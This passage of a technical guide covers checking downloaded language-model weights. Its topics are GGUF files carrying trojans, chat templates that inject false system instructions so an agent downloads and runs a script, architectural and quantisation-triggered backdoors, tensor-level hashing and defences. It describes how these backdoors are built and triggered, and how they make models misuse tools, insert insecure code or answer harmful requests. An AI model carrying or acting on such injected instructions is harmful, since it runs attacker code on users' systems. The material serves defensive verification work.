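The GGUF checks in steps 3 and 7 became more urgent in late November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security vendor Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. The findings are Malspark's own research, published alongside its free scanning tool, gguf-radar.

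The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that programs running GGUF models never read. One copy of the trojan was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes of the file would miss it. The other copy was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. Both models had clean chat templates at first. On 26 November, days after the upload, the attacker replaced these with templates that made the models begin each answer with a command. If a user ran that command, it unpacked and started the trojan.

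The second account, timdedid, published three models whose template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is". If they were present, the template added a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This attack is closer to the running case because the organisation's agent has a terminal and could run the command unless a separate control blocked it. Loading the file alone did not start the malware in either campaign.

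*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) provides some independent confirmation. Cornelißen checked the hub on 29 November and found that it had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another distribution service, and its SHA-256 hash matched the one Malspark had published. Cornelißen did not download that model or test gguf-radar, so the analysis of the trojan and the total of five still depend on Malspark's work.

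The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading because the number counts downloads, which Düzgün acknowledges are not the same as people or infections. The figure of five is also not an estimate of how many malicious models the hub contained, because it covers only GGUF files and Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories in the JFrog case two days before the scan.

According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag Mir2k's files while they were online. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's virus scan, according to its documentation, covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which would exclude the organisation's 4-gigabyte model. Because Mir2k changed the templates after uploading the models, the organisation should also record the exact version it inspected and repeat the inspection before accepting an update.

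### Chat templates as backdoors

A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply, so it can hold a backdoor of its own. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a backdoor works. Its altered template puts a hidden instruction in front of the normal text if the latest user message contains the trigger, and otherwise leaves the text unchanged.

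The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on four programs for running them. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, and they measured no loss without it. The altered templates also hijacked the tools of AI agents, and none of the injection defences supplied with the two agent benchmarks stopped them. A filter that inspects the user's message misses the hidden instruction because the template adds it later.

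Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files. A person reading a template could easily miss the backdoor too, since it took fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, many of them legitimate conditions for tools and reasoning modes. Running the template on sample conversations would reveal the change only if one of them happened to contain the trigger. Comparing the template's text with the publisher's version reveals the extra lines even if the reviewer doesn't know the trigger.

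Such comparisons are practical at scale because most templates are copies. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories. An organisation could keep a list of reviewed templates and hold any others for inspection. It should check the template in the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the download contains a different one. ThreatRoundup suggests supplying a reviewed template when starting the model, which overrides the one in the file.

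### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's architecture, the sequence of calculations that use the weights. An added branch might override the normal result only when it detects a trigger. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) demonstrates this in language models, using added modules that detect trigger words and disrupt the calculation with random noise. The attack needed no training and survived later fine-tuning.

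Retraining doesn't remove such a branch because the branch doesn't depend on learned values. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers reset every weight and retrained on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. In a related user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part.

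The risk depends on where the architecture comes from. A GGUF file names its architecture, and the program that runs the file supplies the calculations. A safetensors model loaded with a standard library and no custom code works similarly. An attacker would then have to compromise the library or a compiler that prepares the model for particular hardware. Formats such as ONNX store the calculations in the model file, so an organisation that accepts these formats has to inspect the calculations as well.

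Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's Guardian scanner has flagged suspected architectural backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow models on Hugging Face. No public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

Another approach is to look for the effects of a hidden branch while the model runs. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a detector that learns how a model's activations normally change from layer to layer. In an image-and-text retrieval task, it detected 92.4% of backdoor activations, with a false positive rate of 9.93%. At that rate, 1,000 clean requests would produce about 99 false alarms, too many for an agent that has to stop at each one. For the organisation in the running case, refusing custom architecture code is easier than looking for a backdoor in it.

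## Verifying a checkpoint by its tensors and not only its files

After inspecting the rest of the package, the organisation can check the weights, most quickly by comparing the hash of each weight file with the publisher's. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, and the difference may be harmless. Hashing each tensor separately lets the organisation ignore differences in how the weights are stored and find differences in the weights themselves.

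### Two ways a file hash misleads

A file hash depends on how the weights are stored on disk. Large checkpoints usually come in several files, called shards. Dividing the same tensors into five shards instead of four changes most or all of the file hashes. Converting a checkpoint from PyTorch's format to safetensors or editing its metadata also changes the hash, even if every weight stays the same. *TensorDex* (2026), which describes a storage system for models, points out that a single changed byte hides everything a file still shares with its earlier version.

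For example, *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark of models for physical simulations, republished its models in September 2026 after removing identifying details. The parameters stayed the same, but removing the metadata altered the files and so changed their hashes. *PDE-OBS* therefore had to publish lists that map each old hash to its replacement. Anyone who relies on those lists has to trust that nothing else changed. With tensor hashes, users could check for themselves that the parameters match.

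A file hash also cannot locate a change. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) points out that the check gives only one bit, match or no match. The result is the same whether a storage fault corrupted one number or an attacker replaced a whole layer. If the organisation has already been running the model, it needs to know which happened, because a damaged file needs to be downloaded again, while a replaced layer means investigating everything the agent has done.

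### Computing a hash for each tensor

For a safetensors checkpoint, a procedure based on Ali and Cassioli's works as follows:

1. Read the header of every file. Stop if a shard is missing, if a name appears twice, or if two tensors claim the same bytes. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) lists overlapping positions among the remaining ways to attack software that reads this format.
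2. Hash the bytes of each tensor.
3. Join the tensor's name, type and shape to that hash, and hash the result. This second hash is the tensor's leaf.
4. Sort the leaves by tensor name, so that the order of the tensors and their division into shards have no effect.
5. Combine the leaves into the root of a Merkle tree and sign the root, or sign the whole list of leaves. The organisation has to decide whose signature to accept, just as it does for file hashes.

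If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data, the leaf is:

leaf = H("tensor:" ‖ name ‖ ":" ‖ type ‖ ":" ‖ shape ‖ ":" ‖ H(data))

Ali and Cassioli illustrate this with a tensor called `attn.weight`, an 8-by-8 array of F32 numbers. Its 64 values take up 4 bytes each, so it occupies 256 bytes, from position 32 to position 288 in the file's data section. The program hashes those bytes with SHA-256. It then hashes the text `tensor:attn.weight:F32:[8,8]:` followed by the first hash, which gives the leaf L₁.

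Their example checkpoint has two more tensors, with leaves L₂ and L₃. The program hashes the leaves in pairs, and when a level has an odd number of entries it pairs the last one with itself:

- N₁ = H("node:" ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)
- N₂ = H("node:" ‖ L₃ ‖ L₃)
- root = H("node:" ‖ N₁ ‖ N₂)

Altering one of the 64 values changes L₁, N₁ and the root, but not L₂, L₃ or N₂. A program can compare this tree with a trusted one, follow the differences from the root through N₁ to L₁, and report that `attn.weight` changed.

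The type and shape must be part of the leaf because the same 256 bytes could also hold a 4-by-16 array of F32 numbers or an 8-by-16 array of 16-bit numbers. The name matters because many tensors in a language model have the same shape, so an attacker could swap the tensors of two layers without changing any weight values, and the model would no longer work as before. The labels "tensor:" and "node:" prevent an attacker from passing off a hash from inside the tree as a tensor's leaf.

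Pairing the last entry with itself allows two different checkpoints to have the same root. If a checkpoint listed the third tensor twice, its four leaves, L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₃, would produce the same root as the original three. The ban on repeated names in step 1 prevents this. A signer can also record the number of tensors beside the root.

Both sides must compute the hash in exactly the same way. Writing the shape as `[8, 8]` with a space would change the leaf. If a program hashes a large tensor in parallel chunks, as Jin and colleagues' audit system does, the final hash also depends on the chunk size, so two programs that use different sizes will produce different hashes for identical tensors. A published tensor hash should therefore come with the name of the hash function, the chunk size and the exact text format.

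A checkpoint saved during training may also store one tensor in several pieces, because many GPUs each held a part of it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that the training software for the Olmo models records the whole tensor's name, type and shape with every piece, along with where the piece belongs. The same tensor can then be reassembled whether eight processes saved it or four. A program that verifies such a checkpoint should put the pieces together before hashing, or the hash will depend on how the tensor was split across the GPUs.

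### An existing tool for GGUF files

The llama.cpp tool *llama-gguf-hash* hashes the tensors in a GGUF model. According to its documentation, ordinary hashing programs cover the entire file, so they can't show whether the tensor data stayed the same after a metadata update. The tool writes a manifest with one hash per tensor and one for all the tensor data together. A user can check the overall hash first, then the individual hashes if it doesn't match.

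By default, the tool uses xxHash, which is fast and suits developers looking for accidental errors but is unsuitable for security checks. It is not a cryptographic hash, so an attacker could construct a different tensor with the same hash. The documentation recommends SHA-256 for users who want assurance about a model.

The source code, Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp*, also shows that the tool hashes only each tensor's raw bytes, not its type or shape. The manifest links each hash to a name, but the overall hash does not cover names. If an attacker swapped the names of two tensors of the same size, the overall hash would still match, and only the manifest's per-tensor lines would reveal the swap. An organisation that uses the tool should therefore keep those lines, which the `--no-layer` option removes, and record the types and shapes separately.

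The tool's check can fail even when the weights have not changed. The overall hash depends on the order of tensors in the file, so it changes if another program writes the same tensors in a different order. Every manifest entry also includes the file's name, so if someone renames the file, the tool reports each tensor as "Not Found".

### How well a tensor tree locates changes

Ali and Cassioli tested their method on synthetic safetensors models with 5, 20 and 80 tensors. In each of eight trials per model, they changed one randomly chosen byte, rehashed the file and compared the new hash tree with the original. As a baseline, they built a conventional flat Merkle tree, which ignores tensors and splits the file into 1-megabyte chunks.

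| | 5 tensors | 20 tensors | 80 tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 140 KB | 526 KB | 1.94 MB |
| Time to build the tensor tree | 1.6 ms | 4.7 ms | 16.5 ms |
| Time to build the flat tree | 0.5 ms | 1.2 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Ratio of the two times | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Tensors left to inspect, tensor tree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tensors left to inspect, flat tree (average) | 5 | 20 | 40.5 |

The tensor tree identified the changed tensor in all 24 trials. Ali and Cassioli say they expected this from the design, which gives each tensor its own leaf, so the trials mainly confirm that their program works. In tests with harder edits, the program correctly reported two tensors changed at once and a tensor converted from F32 to F16, a 16-bit format. It reported a renamed tensor under its new name but did not show that only the name had changed.

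All the test files were under 2 megabytes, thousands of times smaller than the organisation's 16-gigabyte checkpoint. The slowdown of 3.3 to 5.7 times may shrink for real models because their tensors are larger. The test tensors were 2 to 50 kilobytes each, so much of the time went on starting a new hash for each one, whereas the tensors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model average about 55 megabytes. Ali and Cassioli did not test whether the slowdown shrinks, and they expect to need parallel hashing for files of several gigabytes.

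They also concede that a signed flat list of tensor hashes would locate single changes just as well as the tree, though they did not measure this. A tree's main advantage is that a publisher has to sign and store only one 32-byte root, and can prove that a single tensor belongs to the checkpoint by supplying a few neighbouring hashes. For the Llama model's 291 tensors, the proof would need at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes, but the complete list is only about 9 kilobytes. For the organisation in the running case, a signed list is simpler and gives the same protection.

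With either design, a root that doesn't match shows that something differs but not where. To find the change, the verifier needs the original leaves, which cannot be recovered from a tampered file. Ali and Cassioli's prototype downloads an authentic copy of the model, confirms that it produces the expected root, and builds the original tree from it. The verifier could skip that download if the publisher released the list of leaves. A signed list always includes the leaves, which is another advantage.

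The pattern of changed tensors can help explain what happened. The seven-neuron backdoor by Zeng and colleagues altered one layer, so it would change the hashes of only the few tensors that hold those neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning with most layers frozen can look similar, so a small number of changed tensors doesn't prove an attack. Tensor hashing is also practical for large collections of models. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses hashes to find duplicate tensors across models on Hugging Face, so that a hub can store each one only once. Combined with compression, this reduced the storage needed for 1,742 randomly chosen language models by 49.5%.

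Once the organisation knows which tensor changed, it can compare the values with the original's without downloading the whole original model. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for tracing which model another was derived from, reads the header of a file on Hugging Face and then requests only the byte ranges it needs. The organisation could fetch the original version of the changed tensor in the same way, which for an 8-billion-parameter model is usually a download of about a hundred megabytes.

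### Harmless changes that alter a tensor hash

Tensor hashes prevent false alarms caused by differences in sharding and metadata, but other harmless changes still alter the hashes. The organisation needs rules for handling those changes before it compares copies from different sources.

#### Changes of data type

Most large language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format made up of the first 16 bits of an F32 number. Converting BF16 to F32 adds 16 zero bits to every weight. This doubles the file size, to 32 gigabytes in the running example, and changes every tensor hash, although the weights' values stay exactly the same.

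To recognise such a copy, a program can convert both versions to F32 as it reads them and compare hashes of the results. This works because every BF16 or F16 number has an exact F32 equivalent. It does not work for conversions between BF16 and F16, which can lose information in either direction because BF16 covers a wider range and F16 has finer precision. Reducing an F32 checkpoint to 16 bits also usually loses information, unless its values originally came from that 16-bit format.

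The organisation should keep the original hash, which covers the data type, as its main record and use the F32 comparison only to explain a mismatch. Lossy conversions, such as the organisation's own 4-bit quantisation, need a different kind of check.

#### Renamed and fused tensors

Different programs use different names for the same tensor. If a list stores the hash of the data separately from the leaf, a renamed tensor is easy to recognise because the same data hash appears under a new name and the old name is gone. A matching data hash is not enough to accept the change, because swapping two layers would look much the same. The organisation should record the expected new name for each old name and reject any other pairing.

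Some programs also combine the query, key and value tensors in the attention part of a layer into one. The verifier can't calculate the combined tensor's hash from the hashes of the three parts, so the verifier has to split or join the data before hashing it. Some converters also reorder a tensor's rows, which the verifier has to reverse as well.

*BrainSurgery* (2026) presents a tool for editing checkpoints from a written list of operations. One of its examples copies each layer's feed-forward tensors under new names into several "experts", the parallel parts of a mixture-of-experts model, then compares the finished checkpoint, tensor by tensor, with a reference made independently. An organisation can check a converted download the same way, by applying the expected conversion to its trusted copy and comparing the result with the download.

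Tests of that tool also showed that interrupting a save can leave a shard on disk without the index file that maps tensors to shards. A folder can therefore contain a valid shard that belongs to no complete checkpoint. The verifier should compare the index with the shard headers and investigate any file the index does not list.

#### Tied embeddings

A language model uses one large table to turn tokens into numbers and another to turn its final numbers back into a choice of token. Models with tied embeddings use the same table for both. One program may save the shared table once and another may save it twice under different names, so the second checkpoint seems to have an extra tensor.

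The extra tensor is harmless if its data hash matches that of the first table and the configuration marks the two as tied. A verifier should not ignore it because of its name, because if its values differ, some software may load it in place of the shared table. That would let an attacker change the model's output while every original tensor still matched.

### The Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

A mistake in *Pythia*, a suite of 16 language models from EleutherAI, shows where each kind of hash is useful. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each model so that researchers could study how models develop during training. The suite includes pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on a standard dataset and the other on the same dataset with duplicate documents removed.

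Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, investigated whether the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model had been trained on the wrong version of the data. Li needed the step 0 checkpoint to repeat the start of training, and found five generations of the model on Hugging Face. The contents of several did not match their labels.

| Generation | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
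|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No noticeable problem; both generations are identical | No noticeable problem; both generations are identical |
| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost identical to the final deduplicated one | No problem found |
| 5 | The single-file copies have the same fault as generation 4; the sharded copy is the deduplicated model at the same step | No problem found |

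The fifth generation was the main repository, `pythia-2.8b`. Each of its revisions offered the weights as a single safetensors file, a single PyTorch file and a set of safetensors shards. In the revision for step 1,000, both single files contained something very close to a fully trained deduplicated model, while the shards contained the deduplicated model after 1,000 steps. None of the three contained the standard model that a researcher would have expected, and the model they got depended on which format the loading software chose.

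Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found the same fault while studying how a model's internal representations develop, using eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models. Before using them, Xun hashed the weights in each checkpoint and required all the hashes within one model to be different, since training changes the weights between checkpoints. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this test. Xun set the faulty files aside, switched to a healthy version and pinned the exact revision. Checking that the files had the right size and loaded without errors would not have exposed the problem.

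A user had also reported the problem on EleutherAI's GitHub page on 6 March 2026, after finding that the PyTorch checkpoints from step 0 to step 6,300 were byte-for-byte identical. Li's audit, dated 25 February, already mentions that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. Everything in these accounts points to an accident rather than an attack.

File hashes alone could have exposed part of the fault. Exact copies of a file have the same hash, so anyone who compared the hashes of the PyTorch files for different steps would have noticed the duplicates. The sharded files were copies of the deduplicated model's files, and comparing hashes between the two repositories would have revealed that too.

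Comparing the hashes of individual tensors would have shown that the single files and the shards in one revision held different models. File hashes could not show this, because a safetensors file, a PyTorch file and a set of shards have different file hashes even when they hold the same weights. An organisation that downloads a repository with several formats should compare the tensor hashes, or delete every copy except the one it has verified, to avoid testing one model and running another.

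Neither kind of hash could have identified the near copies in generation 4, because a hash can show that two sets of weights differ but not by how much. Li treated each model's weights as one long vector and measured the cosine similarity between models, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The faulty checkpoints scored above 0.99 against the final deduplicated model, while the standard and deduplicated models from an earlier generation scored only about 0.45 against each other.

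The same limitation affected Li's original question. Li repeated the first steps of training on both versions of the data, but no run reproduced the published weights exactly, because different hardware can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The runs on the standard data came slightly closer in every comparison, with cosine similarities of 0.999992 against 0.999990 in one example. Li calls this convincing but not conclusive evidence that EleutherAI trained the "deduplicated" model on the standard data. If so, even the healthy files had a misleading label, and hashing the weights could not reveal it.

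A signature would not have helped either, because EleutherAI itself published the faulty files and any signature it added would have been valid. Xun found the fault by testing a relationship that should hold between the files, and the organisation can run similar tests on its own downloads. For example, it can check that releases with different version numbers have different weights, and that two formats of one release have the same weights.

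### Hashing speed for large models

CoSAI advises users to verify a model again just before loading it, so the time this takes matters. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured hashing times for models of 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The largest, GPT2-XL, was 8.6 gigabytes, about half the size of the organisation's checkpoint. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function.

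The Sentry system loads the weights into GPU memory and then hashes them on the GPU, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the file between an earlier check and loading. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it, but on an A100, a data-centre GPU, Sentry still hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-256 about 52 times as fast as the CPU did.

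Hashing each tensor separately was usually slower, at best about 30 times the CPU's speed for SHA-256. The number of tensors mattered more than the model's size. ResNet152, an image model with 932 tensors, took longer than VGG19, which has more than twice as many parameters but only 38 tensors. An organisation could therefore check one hash of all the weights at every start and hash the tensors separately only if that hash doesn't match.

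Sentry hashes the tensors' values in the order PyTorch lists them. The published algorithms do not include the names, types or shapes, so a signer would have to record those beside the hashes. The signed record stays small even with an entry for every tensor. For ResNet152, it was 294 kilobytes and took 38 milliseconds to sign.

The speed-ups are large partly because the CPU version used for comparison was slow, processing the data as a single stream. The Llama-3.1-8B test by Meiklejohn and colleagues took under two seconds without a GPU because they spread the work over many processors, so an organisation with a large server may not need GPU hashing. When a model is too large to fit in memory, the time spent reading it from storage can matter more than the time spent hashing it.

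In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe a similar system for Intel's GPUs. They write that it reduces the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. They support this mainly with estimates based on the speed of GPU memory, which leave out the time needed to move the model to the GPU. By their own figures, the connection between the computer and the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so moving 100 gigabytes would take about three seconds. Verification in seconds is still plausible, but Gan and Ghodsi's timings for named models are stronger evidence. Intel's sample code hashes whole files, so it would not show which tensor had changed.

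Reading only part of the model would save more time but would not be safe. modelDNA can fingerprint a 7-billion-parameter model of roughly 15 gigabytes in about two minutes over an ordinary internet connection, using 100 to 300 megabytes of data. That sample is enough to recognise a model's family, but it covers at most 2% of the data. An edit to seven neurons could easily fall outside it, whereas a full hash would always detect the change.

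### Using file hashes and tensor hashes together

In the running case, the organisation should verify the publisher's file hashes or signature on the original 16-bit download, then immediately compute its own signed list of tensor hashes from those files. Publishers rarely supply such a list, so this gives the organisation a trusted reference. If a colleague later repacks the checkpoint, or the organisation restores it from a mirror that uses different shards, the new copy's tensor hashes can be compared with the list.

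The two kinds of hash respond differently to the changes that the organisation is likely to meet:

| What happened | File hash | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone divided the same weights into different shards | Differs | Match |
| Someone edited the metadata of a GGUF file | Differs | Match |
| An attacker changed the chat template inside a GGUF file | Differs | Match |
| An attacker added a program after the last tensor | Differs | Match |
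| An attacker changed one weight | Differs | One differs and identifies the tensor |
| The publisher released a model that already had a backdoor | Matches | Match |

Tensor hashes cannot replace file hashes, because they do not cover the parts of a package where attackers have already hidden malicious code. Neither the trojan nor the chat templates in the GGUF models from the account Mir2k would have changed any tensor hash. The organisation therefore needs to hash every file in the package, including the configuration and tokenizer. If a weight file fails that check but all its tensors match, the organisation should still find out what else in the file changed before using it.

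Neither hash can show whether the reference weights were safe, so a model that someone poisoned before publication would pass both checks.

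## Verifying weights that have been quantised, merged or fine-tuned

The organisation in the running case has a signed list of tensor hashes for the 16-bit original, but it plans to run a 4-bit version with an adapter. Quantising, merging an adapter and fine-tuning all change the weights' values, so the hashes will not match the publisher's whether or not someone has also tampered with the weights.

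The organisation can instead check whether an untampered conversion would produce the new weights. The strongest check is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. If that is impossible, the organisation can rely on a signed record of the conversion or, as a last resort, measure how similar the new weights are to the originals.

### Repeating the conversion

Suppose a colleague prefers a popular 4-bit GGUF file from a third party to the organisation's own. To check it, the organisation would do the following:

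1. Verify the 16-bit original against the signed tensor hashes.
2. Install the exact release of the conversion software that the third party used, and record the compiler, processor type and build settings.
3. Read the format of each tensor from the offered file's header, and obtain the third party's calibration file if it used one. This file records which weights matter most on a sample of text.
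4. Convert the original and compare the tensor hashes of the result with those of the offered file.

If the hashes match, the third party did not tamper with the weights during conversion. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack this check would catch, in which a dishonest converter plants a backdoor by choosing which weights to round up or down. Every weight stays within one rounding step of its original value, so the changes resemble ordinary quantisation error.

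A mismatch is harder to interpret, because honest conversions can differ too. Liu and Tsai measured when GGUF conversions produce identical tensors:

| What they repeated | Result |
|---|---|
| The same conversion ten times on one machine, for 16 combinations of platform, build and format | Identical every time |
| One conversion on an ARM machine and an x86 machine, with default builds | Identical for one of four formats |
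| The same comparison with one compiler setting changed | Identical for all four formats |
| Eight published files, using only what their model cards disclosed | One file reproduced |
| The same eight files, with the tensor formats and the compiler setting supplied | Seven reproduced on x86, five on ARM |
| A calibration file, recomputed from the same text | None of 186 entries identical |

The compiler setting matters because it can change the values stored in 4-bit GGUF formats. The weights in a block share a scale, and the converter searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice, and this tiny difference can lead the search to another scale. Turning fusion off had a negligible effect on quality in the one model tested (a perplexity of 10.750 against 10.744), but in September 2026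 it was still not llama.cpp's default.

The one file that did not reproduce on x86 came from an older release, whose output also depended on the instruction set of the machine that built it. The recomputed calibration file typically differed from the published one by less than 0.01%, yet using it changed 141 of a model's 335 tensors. A verifier therefore needs the original calibration file. Even an exact match does not show that the contents of that file were harmless. The tests did not cover GPTQ and AWQ, two other common quantisation methods, which may not be reproducible in this way.

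The organisation also has to verify the earlier conversion of the publisher's safetensors files to a 16-bit GGUF file, which third parties often carry out. Liu and Tsai reproduced that conversion exactly for the one repository they tried.

If the organisation makes its own 4-bit file, as in the running case, it can fix the exact version and build of the software (pinning). It can then convert the model on two separate machines of the same type and require identical tensors. A mismatch could mean that someone has compromised one of the machines.

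### Signed conversion records

Sharif's draft standard includes a record for quantised models that lists the hash of the source weights, the version and hash of the conversion tool, the hash of the output, and the largest error and mean squared error in each layer. The organisation can check that the source hash matches its trusted original and that the output hash matches its download.

A dishonest converter could still list the right source and tool beside the hash of a file made some other way. The error limits would expose crude tampering but could miss a small targeted edit. Liu and Tsai also point out that the draft does not require the calibration file, and that someone on another platform cannot work out from a program's hash how to build an equivalent one.

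One proposal is for converters to sign a list of everything needed to repeat the conversion. Independent parties would then repeat it and publish signed results in a public log, so that users who cannot do the conversion themselves could rely on those results.

Some publishers convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, automatically converts, tests and releases the company's Granite models in GGUF format.

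### Similarity as a fallback

Without the converter's settings or a signed record, the organisation can convert the original as best it can and measure how much the offered weights differ from its own version. Liu and Tsai tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two untampered builds differed in 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the tensor's values. Changing a stored 4-bit value by one step typically shifted the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much, so widespread tampering stood out.

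A verifier who did not know which build the converter had used could miss smaller edits, such as about two million one-step changes spread evenly through the model. A targeted edit evaded all three statistics tested and changed the model's completion of "the opposite of hot is" to "hot", although a similar edit failed on another prompt. Similarity can therefore show that a file is probably a conversion of the right model, but cannot rule out a deliberate change.

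Repeating the conversion for a random sample of blocks has the same weakness. If an attacker changed 100 of the roughly 27 million blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model, the organisation would have to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding a changed one. Converting the whole model would usually be simpler.

### How rounding can hide a behaviour

Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during conversion. An attacker may have prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding activates a harmful behaviour.

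Take a toy model with three weights that refuses a request if they add up to more than 0.65. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1:

| Version | Weights | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original A | 0.24, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.71 | Refuses |
| Original B | 0.18, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.58 | Complies |
| A or B after rounding | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | Complies |

With two decimal places, ten values (0.15 to 0.24) round to 0.2, so 1,000 originals produce the same rounded model. Some of those originals refuse the request and others comply. A refuses the request when tested at full precision, but the rounded model complies.

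In a real model, the rounding errors are spread over billions of weights and normally do little harm. But an attacker who controls the original weights can choose those weights so that the errors combine to produce a particular behaviour. This is called a quantisation-dependent backdoor, and the conversion is its trigger. Repeating the conversion reproduces the backdoor exactly, so comparing hashes doesn't reveal it.

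### Measured effects in GGUF models and agents

Earlier attacks of this kind worked on simple rounding schemes. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that they also work on the more complex GGUF formats, where the scale depends on the weights. Their largest model was Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as the organisation's. The table gives the results for a common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M:

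| Measure | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the altered model seemed to write safer code than the original, which could make people more likely to download it. Quantisation lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 65.7 to 64.6, so an ordinary benchmark would not have exposed the problem.

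A single altered model produced insecure code in all nine GGUF formats tested, with only 11.3% to 44.4% of its code free of detected vulnerabilities, so choosing another format would not have been a reliable defence. The largest gap in code security between the full-precision model and a quantised version was 88.7 percentage points, which Sharif's draft wrongly cites as an "88.7% success rate". The attack does not always work. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and did not get a working backdoor.

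*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studied models that call tools, which are closer to the running case. The researchers altered six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to misuse tools or recommend a chosen company when the input contained a trigger. None of the models misbehaved at full precision. After quantisation, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of triggered cases in the most effective of three formats, which varied between models and tasks.

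In one demonstration, two servers loaded byte-identical weights from disk. The model behaved normally on the server that ran it at 16 bits, but carried out the attack on the server that quantised it to 4 bits during loading. Software that quantises during loading may never write a second file, leaving the organisation no quantised file to hash. Inspecting the original weights did not reveal the attack, because the statistics that Liu and Yan tried were almost the same as for a clean model.

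Liu and Yan recommend testing a model at full precision and in every quantised format, and investigating any difference in behaviour. This would readily expose the attacks by Egashira and colleagues, which needed no special input, but could miss Liu and Yan's attacks unless the test prompts happened to contain the trigger.

### Reducing the risk before quantisation

One defence is to add a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantising them, which disturbs the arrangement the attacker relies on. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the original level of code security, but that the right amount of noise differed between models and too much made the model less capable.

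Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared several defences on four models. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, the undefended quantised model complied with 91.67% of harmful requests:

| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Small amount of noise | 43.33% | +1.74 |
| Ten times as much noise | 0% | −2.68 |
| QuantGuard, which adjusts the rounding | 63.00% | −0.30 |
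| QVec, which counteracts the shift in the weights | 0% | −11.44 |
| ReQOR, the method by Seo and colleagues | 0% | +0.89 |

This was a hard case for QuantGuard, which worked well in most of the other tests. Noise and QVec are hard to tune in practice because users choose their settings by measuring how often the attack succeeds, and the organisation does not know whether there is an attack or what it would do.

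ReQOR avoids this by using harmless text to find where quantisation changes the model's internal calculations most. It then adds a correction that restores the full-precision result there. It relies on the full-precision model being safe, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor that already works at 16 bits.

A defence that changes the rounding also produces a file that differs from a repeat of the ordinary conversion. The organisation should therefore verify the ordinary conversion first, then apply the defence and hash the result. ReQOR leaves the quantised weights unchanged and stores its correction separately, so each part can have its own hash.

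### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

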